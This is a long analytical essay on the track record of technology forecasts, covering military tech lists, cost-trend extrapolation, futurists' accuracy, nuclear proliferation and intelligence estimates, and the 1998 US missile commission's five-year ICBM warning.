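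| Kott and Perconti's category | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sensing and information collection | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons fired at targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles and aircraft | 0.66 |
| Weapons fired at visible targets | 0.50 |

Albright's explanation is that computers and communications had been getting steadily better and cheaper for years by 1967, so a forecaster could extend the trend. Kott and Perconti consider the reasons far from obvious. A simpler possibility is that the information forecasts were easier. "Multispectral sensors will be available" needed much less to come true than a forecast of a combat vehicle that moves over the ground without touching it. Without a baseline, there is no way to tell whether the field was predictable or its forecasts were undemanding.

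The division is also rough. Kott and Perconti's information group includes microwave-beam and electromagnetic-pulse weapons, because those attack electronics, and their physical group includes target-recognition software. In the lowest-scoring category, at most seven of the nine statements could be right, because the forecasts about lasers and electromagnetic guns were contradictory.

Still, the gap appears in three collections that used different judges and different rules. The record on information technologies is the closer comparison for forecasts about code-breaking or surveillance, while the lower figures are closer for forecasts about missiles or pathogens. A forecast that AI will soon let someone make a physical weapon belongs partly to each group, and a good record of predicting the software is a poor guide to predicting the laboratory or factory work.

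### Trend lines as a baseline

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) partly answers Muehlhauser's complaint about baselines. Farmer and Lafond tested a very simple forecasting method on the costs of 53 technologies. For each technology, they made a forecast as if in some past year, using only the data available by then, and compared it with what happened next.

The method takes the logarithm of the cost, y, and assumes that it changes each year by a constant amount μ plus a random shock:

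yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster estimates μ from past changes and adds it τ times to today's value. There are two sources of error. The shocks accumulate, which adds τK² to the variance of the error if K is the standard deviation of one year's shock. The estimate of μ is also slightly wrong, and that mistake is multiplied by τ. With m past changes to learn from, it adds τ²K²/m. So the total is

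K²(τ + τ²/m)

With 20 past changes, this comes to 6.25K² for a five-year forecast and 40K² for a twenty-year one. The model therefore predicts that the typical error, the square root of this figure, is about two and a half times as large at twenty years as at five. Farmer and Lafond found that a version of the model that lets successive shocks be correlated fitted the actual errors well.

The trends in their examples differ widely. Solar modules cost $256 per watt of capacity in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013. The price of coal showed no long-term trend over about 150 years, and nuclear electricity became two or three times more expensive. For several decades, experts forecast American nuclear costs at about a third of their actual level. Farmer and Lafond offer their method as a benchmark for judging other forecasts, not as a replacement for experts.

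Extrapolation applies only to things that already have a price. In 2010, someone could have used a trend line to estimate roughly when lidar would become affordable, but not when a car would cope with unexpected events. In a convergence argument, extrapolation can support the premise that the components will soon be good or cheap enough, but it doesn't help estimate how long combining them will take.

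Even for components, the trend can hide sudden jumps. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, studied 1.74 million catalogue records of electronic components. They analysed 29 capabilities closely, looking for years in which the best products improved by more than about 26%. Nearly 78% of such episodes lasted a single year, and on average the first year supplied 79% of the improvement over three years. The 79% figure is partly a result of the method, because every three-year period they examined had to begin with a large jump.

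They then tried to forecast the next jump for 204 capabilities. Forecasts that used information about the range of products on sale and the competition between manufacturers were no better than forecasts made from the history of the best products alone. Knowing that many firms are crowding into a component market may therefore be of little help in predicting when the component will next improve. This result comes from electronics, where the data are unusually good, and other fields could differ.

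*Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) concludes that no method of extrapolating trends is generally accepted as superior. Its search for studies of trend extrapolation published since 1990 returned 5,498 articles, of which 25 met the paper's criteria.

### The same kind of forecaster, graded generously and strictly

Futurists' scores depend heavily on who grades their predictions. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, commissioned Arb Research to collect and score the predictions that Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein made in their non-fiction. By his count, Asimov was right about half the time, often on points that were not obvious, and Heinlein about 35% of the time. Karnofsky thought this record looked fine for people who were not putting much effort into forecasting.

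The software engineer Dan Luu reached nearly the opposite conclusion about a different group. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, to avoid choosing the names himself, and graded their predictions as written. Patrick Dixon was the most accurate, at 10%. Ray Kurzweil, whose admirers put his accuracy at 86%, got 7%, or four out of 59. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3%. Luu could not score several others because their predictions were too vague or too far in the future.

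Luu also examined the more favourable gradings. Arb had sorted predictions into right, wrong, and "ambiguous or near miss", and Karnofsky left the third group out of his percentages. Luu would count a near miss as a miss. He would also not score some of the statements that Arb marked as right, such as one that computers "may well" come to foster human creativity, because nothing could have shown it to be false. His corrections lower the three writers' scores substantially, but he agrees that they still did much better than the futurists on his own list, so the difference in scores was not due to grading alone.

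The dispute over Kurzweil is partly about how to calculate his accuracy. Volunteers rated 105 of his predictions for 2019 on a scale from true to false, and could skip any of them. Karnofsky took 12% of the predictions to be true, based on the total of all the votes. When Luu averaged the votes for each prediction, only three of the 105 rounded to "true". He objects to counting "weakly true" predictions as correct. He also distrusts the votes, because many of the volunteers came from one online forum, LessWrong, and too few people had rated an earlier set of predictions for 2009.

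A small later test gives some idea of how consistently different graders apply the same scoring rule. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had an AI model extract the predictions from a newspaper article by Asimov and score them on Arb's scale. Ten of these predictions matched ones in Arb's list, and seven of the ten got the same score. The model generally graded more harshly than Arb, and Spicer adjusted its instructions a few times to bring its results closer to Arb's.

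Luu found two people with much better records. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of his nine predictions right, most of them made five to ten years ahead, and the economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his settled bets. Caplan mostly bets against other people's dramatic claims, so his record suggests that such claims usually fail within their deadlines, but it can't show how to recognise the rare one that will succeed. Luu chose both men from memory because they had done well, which he admits could bias the comparison.

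He blames the futurists' failures on applying one big idea everywhere without knowing the subject. Dixon, for example, correctly saw in 1998 that phone lines were getting cheaper, and concluded that homes would have a great many of them by 2005. Lines kept getting cheaper, but people had no use for that many.

### Forecasts that nobody sorted by their reasoning

None of these collections isolates convergence arguments. Mullins's team recorded six attributes of each forecast, including its subject, time horizon and method, but not whether the forecaster had reasoned from the existence of components. The nearest category may be expert opinion, in which ten of 61 forecasts succeeded. But 60 of these came from a single 1964 RAND survey, so the low success rate may reflect that survey more than the method. Mullins also tried to use the six attributes to predict which forecasts would succeed, but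 could not.

The collections supply only a starting estimate for judging convergence arguments. If someone claims that a system will exist by 2035 because all its parts exist today, the relevant comparison is with other forecasts that something would happen by a given date. These came true about 45% of the time on Kahn and Wiener's bold list and about 76% of the time on a less ambitious military one. If the claim is that the system will arrive *around* 2035, the usual rate is about a third or lower. The collections don't show whether the argument from components should raise or lower these estimates.

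Individual forecasts on the lists suggest that the existence of a technology's main components should not change the estimate much. When Kahn and Wiener wrote, nuclear explosives had existed for 22 years, and communications satellites and television sets were both in use. Experts rated satellite broadcasting to homes among the best of the hundred forecasts and nuclear excavation among the worst. Because the main components of both already existed, a reader in 1967 could not have used that fact to decide which forecast to believe.

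Better evidence would come from precise, written forecasts with probabilities and a plan, made in advance, to score them. Muehlhauser found that even the most prominent long-range forecasting exercises seldom met this standard. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with them ever went back to check the forecasts, so the forecasters had little reason to aim for accuracy. Many of the forecasts were too vague to score. A 1964 forecast of a central data store "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991 could be true of several decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands of people or billions.

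The situation had changed little by October 2026, when *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) reviewed attempts to predict which scientific topics would grow rapidly. It identified only one line of work, by the researchers Richard Klavans and Kevin Boyack, that scored such forecasts against a threshold set by someone else. They used the critical success index, which divides the number of correct forecasts by the sum of correct forecasts, false positives and false negatives. The index therefore penalises forecasters for missing topics that grew, which none of the technology collections does. The threshold was 25%, or one correct forecast for every three errors, and the forecasts beat it in six of nine fields over a three-year horizon. Klavans and Boyack also named ten topics that they expected to grow exceptionally after 2018, and promised to score them once data for 2021 were available.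 The 2026 review reports a search for those scores, which found none.

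## Expert and intelligence forecasts about nuclear weapons

Kott and Perconti left nuclear weapons out of their collection, but other researchers have scored forecasts about them. In 1988 and again in 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked a group of forecasters how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, with at least one verifiable test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Unlike most older forecasts, theirs answered a precise question with a probability. The last deadline passed in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

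Only 13 people took part in 1988, including four who had spent a good part of their careers on nuclear weapons or proliferation, and only 34 took part in 1997, including 11 specialists. Each group judged 20 countries, plus terrorist and other non-state groups as a single entry. The researchers had picked countries that had a weapons programme, had abandoned one or could plausibly build a weapon, so someone could have made a convergence argument about most of them.

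After 25 years, the answer to five of the 42 questions (12%) was yes. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. (Pakistan and North Korea count twice, because Tetlock asked about them in both years.) The forecasters' 25-year probabilities were about six percentage points too high on average, so they expected roughly 50% more new nuclear powers than there were. The specialists' probabilities were four points too high. The ten-year forecasts showed no clear bias.

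The specialists still did well, with an average Brier score of 0.05 over 25 years, compared with 0.08 for the others. Someone who always said "no change" would have scored 0.12, and someone who gave every candidate the true base rate, which nobody could have known in advance, would have scored 0.10.

| | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts above 50% that were wrong | 15 of 66 (23%) | 37 of 83 (45%) |
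| Forecasts below 50% that were wrong | 18 of 792 (2%) | 65 of 1,711 (4%) |
| Average 25-year probability for countries that did test | 72% | 52% |
| Average 25-year probability for candidates that did not | 9% | 13% |

The low error rates in the second row are less impressive than they look, because most candidates never tested and a low forecast was usually right. In absolute numbers, both groups had more false negatives than false positives. When a country tested within the forecast period, the specialists had put the probability above 50% in 51 of 75 forecasts, and the other forecasters in only 46 of 160. All these forecasts concern the same three countries, so they are much weaker evidence than their number suggests.

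### A coarse scale and a near miss

Forecasters could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, and Tetlock told them to round down to zero if they thought the chance was closer to zero than to 10%. About 65% of all the answers in the study, which also covered changes of national borders, were zero. Forecasters could not answer 2%, the actual rate over five years, and had to report a 4% chance as zero and a 6% chance as 10%. The rounding barely changes the Brier scores, but it makes a bias of one or two percentage points hard to interpret.

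Tetlock and colleagues also checked how far the results depended on luck. They judged that Iran was the only country for which a different outcome had been at least moderately plausible, so they rescored the forecasts as if Iran had become a nuclear-weapon state between 2008 and 2022. The specialists' advantage over the other forecasters grew from 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. It fell to 0.36 when the rescoring also assumed that Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had acquired nuclear weapons.

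The forecasters would also look less alarmist if Iran's near miss had instead ended in a weapons test by 2013. Both 25-year questions about Iran would then have resolved yes, raising the base rate to seven in 42, or 17%, and removing most of the six-point overstatement.

The specialists kept their lead when the researchers counted only the three countries that tested, or those three plus the countries that most worried monitoring agencies. This suggests that they knew more than a good newspaper would have told any reader in 1997, such as that Sweden posed less of a proliferation risk than Pakistan. Specialists in border disputes and secession had no such lead in their own field. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that this is because the requirements for building a bomb are much better understood than the causes of border changes.

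The 1997 group also forecast whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years. On average, specialists gave an 11% chance and the others gave 18%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if anyone had.

### Two verdicts on American intelligence

Intelligence agencies have been making similar forecasts since the 1940s, and researchers who have read the declassified ones reach opposite conclusions about them. Jonas Schneider reviewed 12 US assessments of worldwide proliferation from 1957 to 1991 (in Wenger, Jasper and Dunn Cavelty, eds., *The Politics and Science of Prevision*, 2020). In eight, analysts strongly overestimated how many countries would seek or acquire nuclear weapons in the period covered, usually ten years. In three, all from the 1960s, they slightly underestimated the number, and in one the errors balanced out. Schneider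 scored only statements that something would happen or was likely, and ignored statements that it "could" or "might" happen.

In an article for Good Authority, Alex Bollfrass uses archival records to examine American, British and German intelligence during the Cold War. He calculates that American and British estimates were correct well over 90% of the time. When agencies erred, they more often underestimated a country's nuclear progress than exaggerated it, and he found that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s.

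Nicholas Miller, in *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021), scored American judgments about individual countries' intentions and found that close to 80% were correct. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper on countries thought to have tried to build the bomb, reports that overestimates of their programmes were much more common than underestimates or correct estimates.

| Study | What it scored | Result |
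|---|---|---|
| Schneider | The net error of each of 12 US worldwide assessments, 1957–1991 | Eight far too high, three slightly too low, one balanced |
| Miller | 199 US judgments about single countries' intentions, 1957–1966 | Close to 80% correct |
| Bollfrass | Cold War estimates of nuclear programmes by several countries' agencies | US and British over 90% correct, with errors mostly underestimates since the 1960s |
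| *Misunderestimation* | US estimates of 16 countries' weapons programmes | Mostly overestimates |

Much of the disagreement between Schneider and Bollfrass arises because they count different things. Suppose analysts assess 40 countries, two of which will build a bomb, and name six future nuclear powers, including the right two. They have classified 36 of the 40 countries (90%) correctly but predicted three times as many nuclear powers as there will be. Assessments of the American estimate of 1974 differ in a similar way. Schneider places it in a period of consistent overprediction, while the online appendix to *Learning to Predict Proliferation* lists 89% of its testable judgments as correct.

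The two studies also score different kinds of statements. Schneider points out that Bollfrass included judgments about past and current activities as well as predictions. Judging correctly what a country is doing now is easier than predicting what it will do over the next ten years.

Intelligence agencies may have expected too many countries to build the bomb while underestimating the ones that were building it, a pattern that fits events in the mid-1960s. After China's first test in October 1964, President Johnson appointed a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defense. It warned that if India and Japan responded with bombs of their own, nothing would stop the spread, and Egypt, Israel, Pakistan, West Germany and others would follow. Of those six countries, only India, Israel and Pakistan ever got the bomb, but Johnson tightened American policy in response to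 the report, so the others can't simply be counted as failed forecasts. In a briefing paper for the same committee, the CIA wrongly judged that Israel had probably decided not to build nuclear weapons.

This reconciliation is hard to square with *Misunderestimation*, which covers countries that apparently did try to build weapons. If the agencies usually underestimated such countries, the paper should have found mostly underestimates. Counting countries instead of individual estimates may explain some of the difference, but probably not a reversal this large. The reconciliation is plausible for Schneider and Bollfrass's findings but unproven for the record as a whole.

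### Why analysts expected too many nuclear powers

Schneider's explanation is that analysts used what a country could do as a substitute for what it wanted. They knew the difference, and from the start their assessments covered capabilities and likely courses of action separately. But they usually knew a lot about a country's reactors and very little about its leaders' plans, so they based their predictions on the reactors.

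A 1985 review by the National Intelligence Council, the body that approves these estimates, came to much the same conclusion. It criticised analysts for making "straight-line projections" of how soon a country could produce enough material for a bomb. The projections gave proliferation "an air of technological inevitability", as though acquiring more of the ingredients would make it easier for a country to decide to build a bomb, and it would eventually build one.

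The pattern of errors supports this explanation. In the late 1950s, analysts wrongly expected several American allies to seek the bomb. The State Department then asked its diplomats to report more on the politics of nuclear decisions, and by 1960 analysts could say with confidence that neither West Germany nor Sweden planned to build one, even though both countries had become more capable of it. The same agencies knew far less about the thinking of India's leaders, and continued to predict an Indian bomb because of unspecified "internal pressures". In 1974, they admitted having "no reliable information" about Taiwan's plans but still thought it would probably have a weapon by the mid-1980s.

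Miller found that the predictions improved quickly. In 1957 and 1958, only 44% of the 32 judgments that a country was seeking or would seek the bomb were correct, compared with 84% of 51 from 1960 to 1966. Miller concludes that the analysts learned from their early failures. Better technology doesn't seem to be the reason. American spy satellites began operating at about the time the estimates improved, but they mostly watched countries other than the ones for which the estimates had improved. Analysts also can't learn much from a photograph of a reactor about what its owners intend to do with it.

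Whether a forecast counts as wrong also depends on which stage of nuclear capability it is judged against. Schneider treats the 1964 estimate's prediction about India as an overprediction because India did not intend to deploy an arsenal. But India set off a nuclear device in May 1974, within the ten years that the estimate covered, so the forecast was right about a tested device and too early about a usable weapon. American analysts later began to forecast earlier stages. Up to 1974 they estimated who would acquire a nuclear weapon, in 1975 who could build an explosive device, and in 1982 who would acquire the sensitive facilities that might help to make one. They conceded in 1982 that the growth of capabilities was fairly easy to predict, but such forecasts are also less useful than forecasts of who will acquire a weapon.

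### The Soviet test of 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, sooner than almost anyone in Washington had expected. The historian Vince Houghton describes the forecasts in War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*. As the Second World War ended, American intelligence agencies thought 1953 was the most likely date. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, predicted it would take the Soviets 20 years to build a bomb, and President Truman thought they would never build one.

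The agencies' date was four years too late, and Groves's was about 16 years too late. The agencies' forecast fails the 30% rule used by Fye and colleagues even if we date it to 1945, which gives it the longest possible horizon. That horizon would be eight years, so for the forecast to pass, the test would have had to come between about mid-1950 and mid-1955.

Groves sought advice on his estimate in May and June 1945 from the heads of the companies that had built the American plants. The president of DuPont thought the Soviets would need at least four or five years to build a plant like his company's, even with the basic plans. The vice president of Union Carbide thought they would need at least ten years for a different kind of plant. The president of Westinghouse thought a third kind might be fully running in a little over three years if the Soviets could use captured German scientists.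 Another DuPont official said the Soviets would not "live long enough to build one of these things".

The shorter estimates were close to the truth, but Groves's final estimate was longer than the minimum any of the three presidents and vice presidents had given. Each man was estimating how long it would take to copy one American plant under Soviet conditions that he considered hopeless. The Soviets did not need every kind of plant or have to use American methods, and Houghton calls the mistake of assuming they did "mirror-imaging". Soviet spies had also supplied information from inside the American project, which saved some work.

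Groves's reasoning was nearly the opposite of a convergence argument. He started from missing components, scarce skills and the difficulty of making everything work together, and predicted a date for the Soviet bomb that was far too late. In June 1948 he still said publicly that the Soviets would have needed at least a decade even with complete American blueprints. But the Soviet government wanted the bomb badly enough to give it enormous resources, and resources could remove many of the obstacles.

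American intelligence had done better a few years earlier. It had correctly concluded that Germany was far behind in the race for the bomb, according to War on the Rocks' review of Houghton's book *The Nuclear Spies*. Jackson writes in *Book Review Roundtable* that Houghton attributes the difference to organisation, since Groves had centralised the effort against Germany under his own command. This explanation is compatible with mirror-imaging, because analysts with good information about Soviet factories would have had less need to reason from American ones.

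### How far to trust officials' confidence

People who make these forecasts have strong professional reasons to judge uncertainty well. Jeffrey Friedman tested how well they do it in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025). Nearly 1,900 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners made about 63,000 judgments, mostly estimates of the percentage chance that a statement about military, economic or political affairs was true.

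Statements that officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% to everything. They had some knowledge, since the statements they considered likelier were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out its benefit. Being less certain about every answer would have improved the scores of 96% of them.

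Friedman also found a bias towards false positives. He gave half of the officials a statement, such as that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half its reverse. The two groups' average probabilities should add up to 100%. Across 280 such questions, the total averaged 110%, and it exceeded 100% on 244 of the questions. People apparently find it easier to imagine why a statement might be true than why it might be false.

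Friedman's example of Iraq's aluminium tubes shows a danger for convergence arguments. In 2002, American analysts concluded that Iraq was importing the tubes to enrich uranium for a bomb. The tubes were in fact for conventional rockets. The analysts were right that the tubes existed and could be used in a nuclear weapons programme, but they gave too little weight to other uses. Friedman recommends estimating the chances of several explanations together, instead of estimating only the chance of the feared one.

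Friedman's results come from quick surveys, mostly about current facts, so they measure intuition rather than the quality of finished intelligence estimates. Overconfidence was even greater for forecasts, although those questions may have been harder. Formal analysis can produce the opposite bias. An earlier study he cites found that 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts were underconfident. Officials who spent about two minutes reading about their predecessors' overconfidence did better, scoring 0.274 on average compared with 0.291 for those who had not (lower is better).

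### What wanting a weapon adds

In the 1970s, Victor Gilinsky, a member of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, warned that nuclear energy programmes offered "the quickest, cheapest, and least risky route to nuclear weapons". In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller quotes him as one of many people who have made this argument since the 1940s. Miller agrees that the components a country gains from such a programme make it more able to build a bomb, but finds that the programme also makes other governments more likely to notice a secret weapons project alongside it and to press the country to stop.

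Schneider counts 40 to 50 countries that could produce what they would need for nuclear weapons. About 35 have at some point started working toward them, and ten have acquired an arsenal. If we take 45 as the number of capable countries, 78% started and 29% of those succeeded, or 22% overall. The number that started depends on what counts as starting. *Misunderestimation* puts it at only 25, in which case 40% succeeded.

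Most countries capable of building nuclear weapons never acquired them, including most of those that took some steps towards doing so. A forecaster who knows only that a country is capable should put its chance of acquiring them at roughly one in five over the whole nuclear age, and lower over any single decade. To do better, the forecaster has to know something about what the government wants and what could change its mind.

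Tetlock and colleagues suggest that four questions might be enough to reproduce most of their specialists' forecasts. The questions are whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it sees a threat to its existence, whether alliances or treaties could calm its fears, and whether sanctions, military strikes or economic help could persuade it to stop. None of them is about whether the country has the components. One forecaster reasoned similarly in 1997, writing that "many states can build the bomb but powerful forces deter them". The forecaster thought India and Pakistan were on the verge of declaring themselves nuclear powers and gave North Korea five to ten years. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006.

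A government's intent to build a nuclear weapon is harder to observe than a reactor. Sometimes there is no decision for spies to discover, because leaders can build up a civilian programme for years without deciding whether they want a weapon, while factions around them argue about it. Governments that have decided may lie, though Bollfrass found that analysts learned a lot from formal commitments, especially from the restrictions a government refused to accept. The reasons for wanting a bomb may also change. Kaplow (2024), in *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation*, argues that nuclear technology has become easier to get and that the strategic environment has shifted, so what drove proliferation in 1945 may not drive it now.

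Forecasters therefore need to judge both a country's ability to build a bomb and its intent to do so. If a country badly wants the bomb, evidence about its components and skills helps them estimate when it will have one, though the estimate can be too late, as it was for the Soviet Union. If a country could build a bomb but has not decided to, the same evidence supports only a conditional forecast, like that of the 1998 missile commission. The Nth Country Experiment, an American test in the 1960s of whether inexperienced physicists could design a bomb, could provide evidence only about ability.

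The small number of actors explains much of the nuclear record. Analysts had to understand a few dozen governments, most of which could be deterred, reassured or bribed. If 2% of capable actors are determined to build a weapon, the expected number of determined builders is about one among 45 capable actors and 100 among 5,000. Low average intent is therefore much less reassuring when many small groups could acquire a capability, although each group would still have to make the components work together.

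## The 1998 missile commission and its five-year warning

The US commission that made the 1998 missile forecast was created because some members of Congress disliked an earlier forecast. In November 1995, American intelligence agencies had judged that no country apart from the major declared nuclear powers would have a ballistic missile able to threaten Canada or the contiguous United States within 15 years. The CIA's *Emerging Missile Threats to North America During the Next 15 Years* (1995) sets out their reasoning. Republicans who wanted a national missile defence found no support for one in that forecast.

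A first review, led by the former CIA director Robert Gates, found in December 1996 that the agencies had a strong technical case, according to PBS Frontline. But Congress's auditors objected in GAO's *Foreign Missile Threats* (1996) that the agencies had stated their main judgment with 100% certainty despite admitting gaps in their intelligence.

Congress then set up the nine-member Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States under Donald Rumsfeld, a former and future defense secretary. It reported unanimously in July 1998. Its *Executive Summary* covered countries, such as North Korea and Iran, with a well-developed missile industry based on the Scud, a Soviet short-range missile. With the foreign help then available, such a country could first fly an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), one with a range above 5,500 km, within about five years of deciding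 to. The United States might not know about the decision for several of those years. Iraq, then under UN restrictions, would need ten years.

### How the commission arrived at five years

The commission based its argument on the components that countries had or were seeking. Iran, for example, had acquired or was seeking "major, advanced missile components that can be combined" into missiles able to reach the United States. Unlike most people who argue this way, the commission also gave reasons to expect the combining to be quick. New missile powers did not need the accuracy, reliability or large numbers that had slowed the American and Soviet programmes. They could buy technology and expertise, and skip tests. North Korea had deployed its 1,300 km No Dong missile after what seemed to be a single successful flight.

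The commissioners also changed the method. They estimated how close a programme might be to a first flight from its inputs, such as money, construction and foreign technology, rather than from its demonstrated progress. This meant extrapolating beyond the hard evidence. They defended it by pointing out that assessments confined to known facts had lagged behind the real programmes by two to eight years.

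The 1995 analysts had also used a five-year figure, but for India, Israel and Japan, which had advanced rocket technology and little reason to build an ICBM. The commission in effect applied the same figure to countries with much weaker industries.

Richard Garwin, a physicist and one of the three commissioners nominated by Democrats, called the differences between the two forecasts "more apparent than real" in *What we did* (1998). He had a point about North Korea, but the forecasts did disagree about Iran and Iraq. The CIA estimated in 1995 that North Korea's Taepo Dong-2 would be operational between 2000 and 2005, with enough range to hit parts of Alaska and the far western Hawaiian islands. The estimate's headline judgment excluded Alaska and Hawaii, whereas the commission counted all fifty states. For Iran and Iraq, the agencies held in 1995 that neither could build an ICBM in under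 15 years, regardless of its intentions.

### A launch and a new milestone

On 31 August 1998, less than seven weeks after the commission reported, North Korea tried to put a satellite into orbit with a three-stage rocket, the Taepo Dong-1. The third stage failed, but American analysts had not known it existed.

The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Foreign Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States* (1999) moved towards the commission's view. It projected that by 2015 the United States would most likely face an ICBM threat from North Korea, probably from Iran and possibly from Iraq. Most of the analysts thought North Korea would test the Taepo Dong-2 in 1999 unless politics delayed it.

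Some of this change came from a new definition. The agencies had previously dated a threat from a missile's deployment, and now they dated it from the first flight test, which by their own account brought the dates forward by a few years. An analyst who expected a first test in 2006 and deployment in 2011 would have reported no threat by 2010 under the old definition and a threat from 2006 under the new one, without learning anything new about the missile. The No Dong gave the agencies a reasonable argument for the change, but the new definition makes the 1995 and 1999 dates hard to compare.

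In the National Intelligence Council's *Foreign Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States* (2001), the agencies kept the same three countries and the same 2015 horizon, though one agency thought an Iranian ICBM unlikely by then. They distinguished two kinds of forecast. A "could" date, like the commission's five years, assumed that a government tried to field a missile as fast as possible and met no significant delays. A "likely" date allowed for technical trouble, politics and motives. The agencies judged that countries were much less likely to test missiles by the "could" dates than by the "likely" ones.

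### Three countries at four dates

| By | North Korea | Iran | Iraq |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2003 | One failed satellite launch (1998); no ICBM test | A 1,300 km missile with mixed test results; no ICBM test | A US-led invasion had removed the government; no ICBM test |
| End of 2010 | Taepo Dong-2 launches failed in 2006 and 2009 | First satellite launched on its own rocket (2009); no ICBM test | No ICBM test |
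| End of 2015 | First satellite in orbit (2012); no ICBM test | No ICBM test | No ICBM test |
| December 2026 | First ICBM test in July 2017; ICBMs that can reach the United States | No known ICBM test | No ICBM test |

The next table shows how the four forecasts scored against these events. The commission's score is based on the assumption that North Korea and Iran had already decided by July 1998 to acquire ballistic missiles that could reach the United States.

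| Forecast | North Korea | Iran | Iraq |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995: no missile able to reach the contiguous states by late 2010 | Right | Right | Right |
| 1998 commission: first ICBM flight within about five years of a decision (ten for Iraq) | 14 years too early | Too early, by 23 years so far | Void, because the ten years assumed an end to UN controls and a government that still wanted the missile |
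| 1999: ICBM threat by 2015 "most likely" (North Korea), "probably" (Iran), "possibly" (Iraq) | Right if a satellite launcher counts, otherwise two years too early | Too early | Too vague to score |
| 2001: the same threats before 2015 | As for 1999 | Too early, though the dissenting agency was right | Most agencies thought a test unlikely, and none came |

The 1995 estimate did best, but its prediction was also the easiest to get right. "Not within 15 years" is correct whether the missile comes in year 16 or never, and predictions that no new country will acquire a rare weapon are usually right, as they were for most of Tetlock's nuclear candidates. Because the analysts were certain, their Brier score was a perfect 0, but one outcome can't show that their certainty was justified. Even these relatively sceptical analysts expected the Taepo Dong-2 too early. It first flew in 2006 and failed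 within a minute.

The 1999 forecast for North Korea looks better under the 30% rule. It looked 16 years ahead, and North Korea tested an ICBM two years after the deadline, well within the window. The Taepo Dong-2 test expected in 1999 was forecast only months ahead but came seven years late, far outside the window.

### The case that the warning was wrong

In *Rumsfeld Reprise?*, Greg Thielmann assessed the commission in 2003, five years after it reported. He had recently retired from the State Department's intelligence bureau, the only agency to have dissented publicly from the new consensus. By then, none of the emerging missile states had tested a missile with even half the range of an ICBM. He concluded that the commission had been wrong about what these governments intended, how fast they could work, or both. Joseph Cirincione's *The Declining Ballistic Missile Threat* (2003) had made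 the same observation about North Korea and Iran a few months earlier.

Thielmann argues that the commission erred by treating the path from a Scud to an ICBM as a straight line. An ICBM needs several stages that separate and ignite in flight, a guidance system that works over thousands of kilometres, and a warhead that survives the heat and vibration of re-entering the atmosphere. Each is a separate engineering problem, and even the most advanced countries had suffered serious setbacks in solving them. North Korea also had no long test range with instruments to show what had gone wrong, and most potential suppliers had promised to withhold the foreign help the commission took for granted.

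He also criticised the agencies' 1999 estimate for lowering the milestone from "initial operating capability" to a first flight test, and for emphasising what could happen over what was likely. The 1998 rocket, for example, became a potential ICBM with a light payload. Critics called this imagined weapon the "golf ball of death", and analysts understood that a payload that light could not be nuclear.

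The dates support Thielmann, but his list of obstacles is less well supported. North Korea had already separated stages in flight in 1998. The 1995 analysts, who were not alarmists, expected any country that could meet the other challenges to have little difficulty building a crude re-entry vehicle. Most of them named propulsion as the main obstacle, and a minority named guidance. North Korea's first ICBM flew in July 2017 with a new engine it had publicly tested on the ground only that March, which fits both the majority's view and the slowest-hurdle model. In 1998, people who agreed that steps were missing disagreed about which would take longest.

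### The case for the commission

Garwin had already answered Thielmann's main charge in late 1998, when he wrote that the commission "did not say" that an ICBM threat would actually emerge within five years. It judged what these countries could do if they gave their missile programmes high priority, funded them fully and made good use of foreign help. Garwin opposed the missile defence system that the report's admirers wanted, so the incentives people have to issue warnings don't easily explain why he signed the report.

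His reading fits the commission's main forecast but not all of its language. The summary also describes North Korea and Iran as "even now pursuing" the means to threaten American territory directly, and calls this "not a distant threat". A reader could reasonably conclude that both governments had made the decision and that the five years had begun.

The Lexington Institute argues in *Intelligence Leak Confirms Missile Threat Commission's Predictions* that the commission's findings "have stood the test of time remarkably well". It cites a leaked assessment that North Korea could make a nuclear weapon small enough for a long-range missile, and the country's successful satellite launch. It concedes that the threats took more than 15 years to mature, which is more than three times the period in the warning.

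The commission can more plausibly claim to have been right about secrecy. It said that American intelligence would miss important developments, and within weeks North Korea had flown a rocket with a stage that nobody in Washington expected. But the surprise was about the rocket's design, not about whether North Korea had decided to build an ICBM. The agencies say they had known since 1994 that it was pursuing one.

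Much of the dispute comes down to which of the four rungs, from component to harm event, the scorer has in mind. The commission itself used two. In one place it gave five years to a "first flight", which is a test of an integrated system, and in another it gave the same five years to being able to "inflict major destruction", which requires a usable weapon. For North Korea, the possible arrival dates after July 1998 are:

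- August 1998, if a failed satellite launch that demonstrated some ICBM technologies is enough
- July 2006, if the Taepo Dong-2's failed flight counts
- December 2012, if a working satellite launcher counts
- July 2017, if it must be an ICBM test

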